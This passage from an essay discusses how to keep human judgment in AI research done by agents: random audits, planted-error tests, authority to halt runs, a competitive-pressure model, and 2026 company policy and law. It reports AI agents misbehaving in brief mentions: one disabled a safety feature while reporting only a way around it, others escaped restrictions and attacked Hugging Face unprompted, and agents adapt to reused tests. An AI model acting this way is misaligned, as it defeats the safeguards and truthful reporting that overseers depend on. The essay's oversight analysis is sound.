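One example of later scrutiny is A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose researchers reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. Other scientists questioned whether the products had been identified correctly and whether they were new. In a later correction, the A-Lab researchers explained that the compounds were new to the laboratory's prediction system and not necessarily to science. They also reanalysed the measurements by hand, confirming 36 of the 40 syntheses they retained and leaving four inconclusive. The reanalysis wasn't blind, but the correction shows that re-examining a result can confirm most of it and still change what it means.

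Agents can also do blind replications, cheaply enough to cover many more results than people can, although copies of one model may share a mistake. Whoever replicates a result should also keep the final test away from the agents that produced the result. *Agentic Auto-Research is Fuzz Testing* (2026) makes this point about automated research in general, because agents that can reuse the final test will start to adapt to it.

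### Dividing 120 hours of review

People can't replicate or even read most of what agents produce. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. The survey finds that AI consistently produces research faster than it can show the research to be correct, and that the most reliable arrangement keeps researchers responsible for judgment and interpretation. Under that arrangement, someone has to decide what those researchers will read.

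Suppose a company's agents deliver 3,000 results a day, and a proper review of each takes an hour. Twenty reviewers, each with six hours a day for careful work, could review 120 results, or 4 percent. Reviewing all of them would take 500 reviewers.

On a given day, 30 of the results are going into a training run. If the reviewers chose 120 results at random, they would read only about one of those 30. They could instead spend 60 hours on those 30, at two hours each, and the other 60 hours on random audits of the remaining 2,970 results.

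Suppose that 2 percent of results are flawed and that a reviewer notices half of the flaws she meets. Each audit then has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw, and the chance of at least one find in a day is:

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 0.45

Reviewers sample each day from a pool that contains about 59 flawed results. Their audits find at least one on about 45 percent of days, but they catch only 0.6 a day on average, so they filter out almost none of them.

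The audits are valuable because they measure how often flaws get through. Over a month of 20 working days, the reviewers would do 1,200 audits and find about 12 flaws. If they notice half the flaws in the work they audit, that result is consistent with a flaw rate of roughly 1 to 3.5 percent, allowing for chance. If the true rate doubled from 2 to 4 percent, the expected number of finds would rise to 24 a month. The company would probably notice the increase within weeks, but it couldn't tell from one bad day. Engineers can also use the finds to see what kinds of flaw are getting through and write automatic checks for the common ones.

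This works only if the sample is random. If an agent picks the 60 results, or can predict which ones people will read, the audits cover only what the agent lets people see.

People reviewing a result may not yet know whether it will matter, although the example assumes they do. An unremarkable result from March may become the basis for a training run in May. The company would need to do the two-hour review when someone selects a result for the run, and extend it to the earlier results that result depends on.

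### Planted errors

The audit estimate depends on how many flaws reviewers notice, and the assumption that they notice half could be badly wrong. A planted-error test measures the share they actually notice. Someone inserts known mistakes into work awaiting review and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airport security uses the same method when it adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

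If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 39 to 78 percent. They may be missing a quarter of such errors or more than half. Catching 16 of 20 in the next test would be weak evidence of improvement, because chance could easily produce that change. Planting about four times as many errors would roughly halve the width of the interval. If reviewers caught 48 of 80, it would run from 49 to 70 percent.

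Knowing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch helps the company tell whether a change in its approval rate came from better agents or less careful reviewers. Suppose audits find flaws in 1 percent of results. If reviewers catch 60 percent of flaws, about 1.7 percent of results are flawed (1 divided by 0.6). Given the interval for the catch rate, the true figure could range from 1.3 to 2.6 percent. The company should also count how often reviewers reject sound work, since someone who rejected everything would score 100 percent on planted errors.

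Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert. In the example above, each reviewer does three random audits a day, so she would meet a real flaw about once in 17 working days and notice one about once in 33. It would be hard to keep looking carefully when she finds flaws so rarely. Planting one error per reviewer each month would nearly double the number of flaws she meets in audits and take up only one audit in 60.

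The interval covers chance variation but not the difference between planted errors and real ones, which may be larger. People can plant only mistakes they can imagine, and reviewers may find these easier to spot than mistakes no human would make. It would help to plant errors that agents have actually made, such as reintroducing leaked test questions or shifting every label in a data file by one frame. Each planted error also needs an entry in a protected list and a firm rule for removing it, or the test could put a flaw into the next model.

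*Human-Guided Agentic Research* proposes a similar method for choosing software. Researchers would insert known failures into clean records of agents' work, then test how accurately people interpret the records in different interfaces. This would compare interfaces by what people notice rather than which they prefer, which matters given the trade-off that Buçinca and colleagues found.

### Authority to stop

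In the failed cross-validation run, AutoResearchClaw's checks flagged identical conditions and results with no variance. The run continued because the warnings were not set up to halt it. A human reviewer's objection can be equally ineffective if it is recorded in a comment box while the training run starts on schedule.

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access, require a rerun or contest an output before others rely on it. They also say this work needs dedicated time and training and should be a recognised part of the job. Someone who does it informally, on top of a full workload, will seldom have time to use that authority.

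A company can test this authority by holding an unannounced drill with a realistic alarm and timing how long the run takes to stop. The company would also benefit from tracking what happens to people who stop a run because of a false alarm. If the next promotion goes to someone who has never stopped a run, colleagues will learn to wait for more certainty before stopping one.

### Regular unaided work

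Practice without AI is meant to preserve reviewers' ability to recognise a bad experiment. Junior researchers probably need it most, since the evidence of harm from AI use is stronger for learners than for experts.

If each of the twenty reviewers spends one working day in twenty analysing an experiment without AI, the practice takes only 5 percent of their time. If the experiment comes from the random audit sample and the reviewer doesn't see the agent's conclusion, her analysis also serves as a blind replication. When her conclusion differs from the agent's, the company learns that either the agent or the reviewer has made a mistake.

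This works only for experiments that one person can analyse in a day. As agents take on larger projects, the researcher may have to choose one part of the analysis to do, such as recalculating the main result from the original measurements.

### Designing and testing a whole workflow

The 9A Framework, which Zheng and colleagues published in October 2026, is a way of describing a complete arrangement of people and AI so that others can compare it with alternatives. Its name comes from nine concepts in three layers:

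- Organisation covers the work a project needs (activity), who does it (actor) and who can make consequential decisions (authority).
- Coordination covers who gets which information (awareness), how participants examine and settle each contribution (accountability) and when to change the arrangement (adaptability).
- Evaluation covers what the system produces and at what cost (achievement), which design choices made the difference (attribution) and how good the evidence for this is (assurance).

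Under the framework, a lasting project record lists every contribution as accepted, rejected or deferred, with a written reason. If the researcher in the long-task example accepted the gain despite a doubt about the grader, a colleague planning the core run months later could find that doubt in the record. People may also review some kind of work closely at first and delegate more of it once evaluation has established that the agents are reliable. Planted errors and random audits could provide evidence of that reliability, whereas SmartPause relies on past approvals.

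Attributing a gain to one part of a workflow requires a carefully controlled experiment. To test whether an independent critic improves research, one would compare the same system with and without the critic, using the same model and the same total amount of computing, including what the critic uses. Otherwise the extra computing might explain the gain. Zheng and colleagues also count the human time and effort a workflow takes, which an experiment with scripted guidance can't measure.

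The framework is conceptual, and its creators say nobody has tested its proposed relationships in real scientific work. They also accept that simple assistance or mostly autonomous agents may be better for limited, low-risk tasks that are easy to verify.

*Human-Guided Agentic Research* proposes user studies that could fill some of this gap. They would examine how often people should give guidance, how many agents one researcher can manage, and how to summarise agents' work without hiding what matters. The paper focuses especially on exploratory research, which has a direction but no defined end point. No fixed signal shows when such work has gone off course, and one unnoticed error can invalidate every line of work that branches from it. In one case from the author's own work, an agent reported that it had found a way around a safety feature. The author discovered only several exchanges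 later that the agent had switched the feature off.

Some readers doubted that the effort would last. One commenter thought the agenda focused on the failures of current models, noted that such tools and frameworks are often short-lived, and asked why agents with good research taste and faithful behaviour would need special tools around them. The author replied that the aim is to discover principles, like those of good cockpit design, that future agents could use when they build the tools themselves. The author conceded that the case is weaker if agents become as capable and well aligned as people, but doubted that this would happen soon or that anyone could currently tell when it had.

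The commenter's doubt applies to some design choices more than others. A screen that highlights today's typical shortcuts may be obsolete within a year. Random audits and planted errors test how agents and reviewers currently behave, so they remain useful as that behaviour changes, provided someone can still recognise a flaw. The results could also justify removing a checkpoint if reviewers there catch nothing that the automated checks miss. The need for authority to stop research depends least on agents making mistakes, because people may also want to stop research that is going as planned.

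## The competitive pressure to remove the steps

As agents get faster, waiting for people takes up a larger share of research time. A company that waits may therefore fall behind one that doesn't, even if both would prefer that everyone wait.

### How faster agents make waiting more expensive

As a formula, Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster:

speedup = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

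Here h is the share of the original time that human judgment takes, and s is how many times faster everything else becomes. If judgment takes 10 percent of a project's time and agents do the rest 50 times faster, the project speeds up by 1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 ÷ 50), or about 8.5 times. If the company also halves the judgment time, the speedup rises to about 14.7 times.

The table shows how long a project that used to take 100 days would take, depending on how much of the original 10 days of judgment the company keeps.

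| Speed of the other work | 10 days of judgment | 5 days | None |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 100 days | 95 days | 90 days |
| 10 times faster | 19 days | 14 days | 9 days |
| 50 times faster | 11.8 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days |

Dropping the judgment steps would make the project about 1.1 times as fast without agents, and about 6.6 times as fast with agents that work 50 times faster. The steps take ten days in both cases, but a manager using agents has a much stronger incentive to drop them.

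Human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company suggests that finding and fixing bottlenecks may become the most important skill for any organisation. A company can fix the review bottleneck by giving reviewers better tools or limiting what unreviewed code can affect. It can also review less, which is cheaper.

The calculation assumes that agents sit idle while people think. Agents can usually work on something else, so a slow decision delays one project while the others continue. The number of decisions people can make then limits how many projects the company can complete. If each project needs ten days of a senior researcher's judgment, ten such researchers can complete at most one project a day, however many agents they have.

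Measured speedups are also far below 50-fold. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence and that its spending on computing power had grown faster than its models' abilities.

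### A game with two companies

Suppose two equally matched companies, A and B, each decide whether to keep their judgment steps or drop them. Three quantities affect the outcome:

- **g** is what a company gains by getting ahead, or loses by falling behind.
- **r** is the harm to both companies each time one of them drops its steps, for example from accidents that turn the public against AI.
- **c** is the cost to the company that drops its steps, such as lawsuits or lost customers.

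Each payoff is relative to the case where both keep their steps. If A drops its steps alone, A gets g − r − c and B gets −g − r. If both drop them, neither gets ahead, and each gets −2r − c. The table uses the invented values g = 5, r = 2 and c = 1.

| | B keeps its steps | B drops its steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A keeps its steps** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −7, B: +2 |
| **A drops its steps** | A: +2, B: −7 | A: −5, B: −5 |

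The two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by dropping its steps whether B keeps its own (+2 instead of 0) or drops them (−5 instead of −7). B faces the same choice, so both companies drop their steps and end up at −5, although each would have had 0 if both had kept them.

In this model, a company gains by dropping its steps whenever g is greater than r + c. The condition leaves out harm to the public unless someone makes the company pay for it. The trap applies only to steps that do some good. If a signature catches nothing, both companies can drop it and nobody is worse off.

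Real companies make this choice repeatedly, which can give them a reason to keep the steps. If A drops its steps and B responds by dropping its own, A gains 2 for one round and then loses 5 in every later round. A then does better by keeping its steps if the chance that the race continues after each round is at least 2/7, or about 29 percent. If A can hide the change for six rounds, that chance has to be at least 81 percent. Restraint therefore depends on how quickly companies can see what their rivals are doing and on whether they expect the race to last. A company that expects a short lead to decide the race has little reason to fear retaliation.

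### What weakens the trap

The pressure to drop the judgment steps is weaker if computing power is the main limit on research. Suppose 40 of the 100 days in the earlier example go to running experiments on chips, which agents can't speed up, and 50 go to coding and analysis, which agents do 50 times faster. The project then takes 51 days with the judgment steps and 41 without them, so dropping the steps makes it only about 1.2 times as fast. OpenAI says computing power limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

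An incident can delay a company longer than a judgment step would have. OpenAI paused part of its training twice in 2026 after its agents broke out of their restrictions. But a company that skips a judgment step saves time immediately and may not have an incident for months, if it ever does. It may also expect any incident to be mild.

Job applicants and customers can reward caution. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses recruitment to spread responsible practices. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people have done this. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

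In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that applicants may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would give its rivals a false impression. The post's bigger objection is that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a race to build more powerful AI. Recruitment probably does more than customers to protect internal judgment steps, because researchers can ask colleagues how a company works, while customers see only the finished model.

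Insurers could raise c by charging more to a company that drops its steps. To do that, they would need to know whether people at the company were making real decisions and to put a price on disasters that have never happened. A large enough disaster could also exceed any policy's coverage, so the company's owners would not bear the full cost. Liability has the same limit, but it gives companies a reason to care about smaller harms. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with new safety laws.

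### What strengthens it

Secrecy increases the competitive pressure. Anthropic notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. A missing judgment step is even easier to hide, because the approval form looks the same to an outsider whether or not anyone read the results.

A lead in AI research may also grow by itself, because a better model can speed up work on the next one. This raises g and makes it riskier to wait for a rival's next move. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 may add pressure from shareholders who want growth.

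Some companies don't seem to regard less human involvement as a loss. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* quotes Elon Musk as saying in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's models. He thought the process might become fully automatic by the end of the year, and no later than 2027. The two-company game assumes both sides want to keep the steps, so a rival who sees no harm in dropping them is harder to bargain with.

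Governments add to the pressure when they treat AI as a contest between countries. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the same proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### What companies said and did in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge had applied regardless of what competitors did.

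In a fuller argument in June, Anthropic wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front. It expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it.

This is a reasonable argument against stopping all work while several rivals are close behind. It is a much weaker reason to drop a single decision that takes a few days, because a company is unlikely to lose its lead in that time. A conditional promise can also leave every company waiting for another to go first.

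#### The employees' letter and Piper's criticism

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter about automated AI development. It asked for government support for an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. This was a request for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In September, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

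Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that AI companies will remove people from the research process by pursuing their goals. She expects agents to do most of the research and people to read reports that agents wrote. As progress speeds up, she argues, the next report will arrive before anyone has finished the last. Her central claim is that people don't have enough attention to monitor as many agents as the companies want to run. She also reports that the share of OpenAI's research computing power that went to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

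OpenAI would dispute the title, since it says it wants an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Piper also writes that the plan is for the following spring, whereas the OpenAI announcement she quotes sets a target of March 2028. But her argument doesn't require anyone to abolish supervision, because a company could keep every approval step and still lose control if its reviewers had no time to judge what they approved.

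#### Amodei's September essay

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers.

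The essay proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and speed, and governments would seek agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone without weakening its position much. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed it, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back releases instead. That would protect the public from some dangerous products, but it would not preserve human decisions about research, and the unreleased models could go on building their successors.

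#### Computing power that moved elsewhere

Figures that OpenAI published in September show that when a company restricts one kind of research, the computing power it uses for other research can rise. On August 7, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell a further 59.2 percent. Computing power for other models rose 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline.

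These percentages imply that the other models were already using almost three times as much computing power as Astra. They also imply that the restriction reduced the total computing power used for training by only about 2 percent, although much less training involved the model that worried OpenAI.

If a company required careful human decisions only for its largest models, its researchers might likewise move their experiments to smaller models with fewer checks. That could be an improvement if the smaller models were safer, or a loophole if the results were later used in the large ones. The figures cover one week at one company, so they can't show whether the shift would have lasted.

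#### Anthropic's November delay

By November, Anthropic had accepted some delay without waiting for its rivals. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved staff into security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

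The company also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. A company that can accept these delays is probably freer to keep its judgment steps than the simple game suggests. The delays don't show how the company would behave if a rival were about to overtake it.

### What the law required in December 2026

The main AI laws in force in December 2026 don't appear to have required a person to choose research problems, interpret results or approve training runs inside an AI company.

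Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring human judgment steps. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit and policing, but not AI research. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

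The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development done before a product goes on the market. A company that sells a model and also uses it to build a successor probably couldn't claim the first exemption for that model, but it could probably claim the second for much of its work on the successor. Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't reserve particular research decisions for people.

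The United States had no federal equivalent. In February, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* found no specific legal limits on what companies could do with AI systems produced by recursive self-improvement. In November, Amodei was still asking Congress for rules on internal training.

Some states have gone further, mainly by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally. A company could comply while agents made most of its research decisions, as long as its published plan allowed that. New York's RAISE Act, which also relies on safety plans and incident reports, doesn't take effect until January 2027.

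A legislature can require a person to make certain judgments. Illinois did this in 2025 with a law that covers psychotherapy but not AI research, and that requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI produces.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. It is voluntary, so a company can stop complying without breaking the law. According to InfoCom, Amodei objected that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

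### Disclosure

Mandatory disclosure would make it harder for a company to drop its human judgment steps unnoticed. OpenAI wants the law to require it and its rivals to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Companies could also report the indicators of delegated judgment that Chan and colleagues proposed.

The reports are useful only if they are accurate. Alan Chan, who led that work, told reporters in September that companies can't be trusted completely to report on the safety of their own models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies' published tests may not represent how they use the models internally. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off during the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

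A company can also write its report to satisfy the law and follow different rules in practice. In thezvi's view, Anthropic has shown this is possible by writing a compliance document for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Having two documents makes it harder to know which one governs Anthropic's decisions, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic misled anyone.

Disclosure could speed up the race. If B learns that A has dropped its reviewers and is moving twice as fast, B may do the same. In the repeated game, early detection protects the steps only because A expects B to respond this way and wants to avoid it.

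### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company can check its reports against what it does. Amodei wants them to have employee-like access, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. They could watch how long reviewers spend on a decision, read the results that reviewers approved, and see whether anyone acts on objections.

According to thezvi, the access has been narrower in practice, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions of METR's November report illustrate the problem. Even evaluators with full access may reassure the public without giving it the evidence if they can publish little of what they see.

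Embedded evaluators also can't stop a training run themselves, so if they report that it has no real human approval, someone else needs the power to stop it. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government authority to block the deployment of dangerous models. Amodei's November plan would also let the government block training or internal use if a model's abilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safeguards. This power would cover decisions about what goes into the next model, which a company makes well before release.

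### Minimum human involvement by law

Chan and colleagues raise the possibility of governments requiring a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. Such a rule would be hard to design. An inspector can easily check that five people signed a form or that a review lasted three days, but a company could meet both requirements without anyone seriously evaluating the work. Requiring reviewers to have independent information and a real choice would better serve the rule's purpose, though it is much harder to enforce.

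Penalties can compensate for weak enforcement up to a point. In the two-company game, a company that drops its steps gains 2. A fine removes that gain if the fine times the chance of getting caught exceeds 2. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 4, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 20. Anthropic's June policy suggests penalties that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Its rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations by companies that have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A smaller competitor could therefore legally drop its steps.

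Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help improve future ones. This is easier to check than the quality of a decision, because inspectors would mainly need to know when the company finished the model and when it first used it for that work. If each generation had to wait for the one before it, this period would allow about four to six generations a year, while Anthropic's own 14 days would allow 26. But agents running on an older model could continue the research during the wait, and OpenAI's August figures suggest that computing power would move to them.

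A waiting period gives people time to evaluate a model but doesn't require anyone to do it. Companies would still need someone to study the model during those weeks, and that person would need the power to keep it out of the research afterwards.

*Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI companies. The essay warns against broad rules that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, because they could hold back areas such as medicine. Rules limited to large training runs and access to new models would avoid much of that harm. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports on a more drastic measure, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI.

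### Verified agreements

An agreement could let companies keep their human judgment steps without fear of losing to one another. Anthropic writes that a credible pause would require several leading labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic cites nuclear arms control as evidence that verification is possible, but notes that those verification systems took decades to build.

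Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. The AI Futures Project suggests that it may be good to start with regulation in the United States, where one government can bind several of the leading companies, before seeking an international agreement.

An agreement to preserve human judgment would be harder to verify than a pause. Inspectors could check a pause by looking for chips running when they should be idle, but under this agreement agents would be running legitimately whether or not people were really judging their work. To know whether a reviewer's approval meant anything, inspectors would have to see what she had rejected, or plant errors in the work she reviewed. Both would require access to a rival's or another country's research that companies have so far been reluctant to give even to evaluators they invited.
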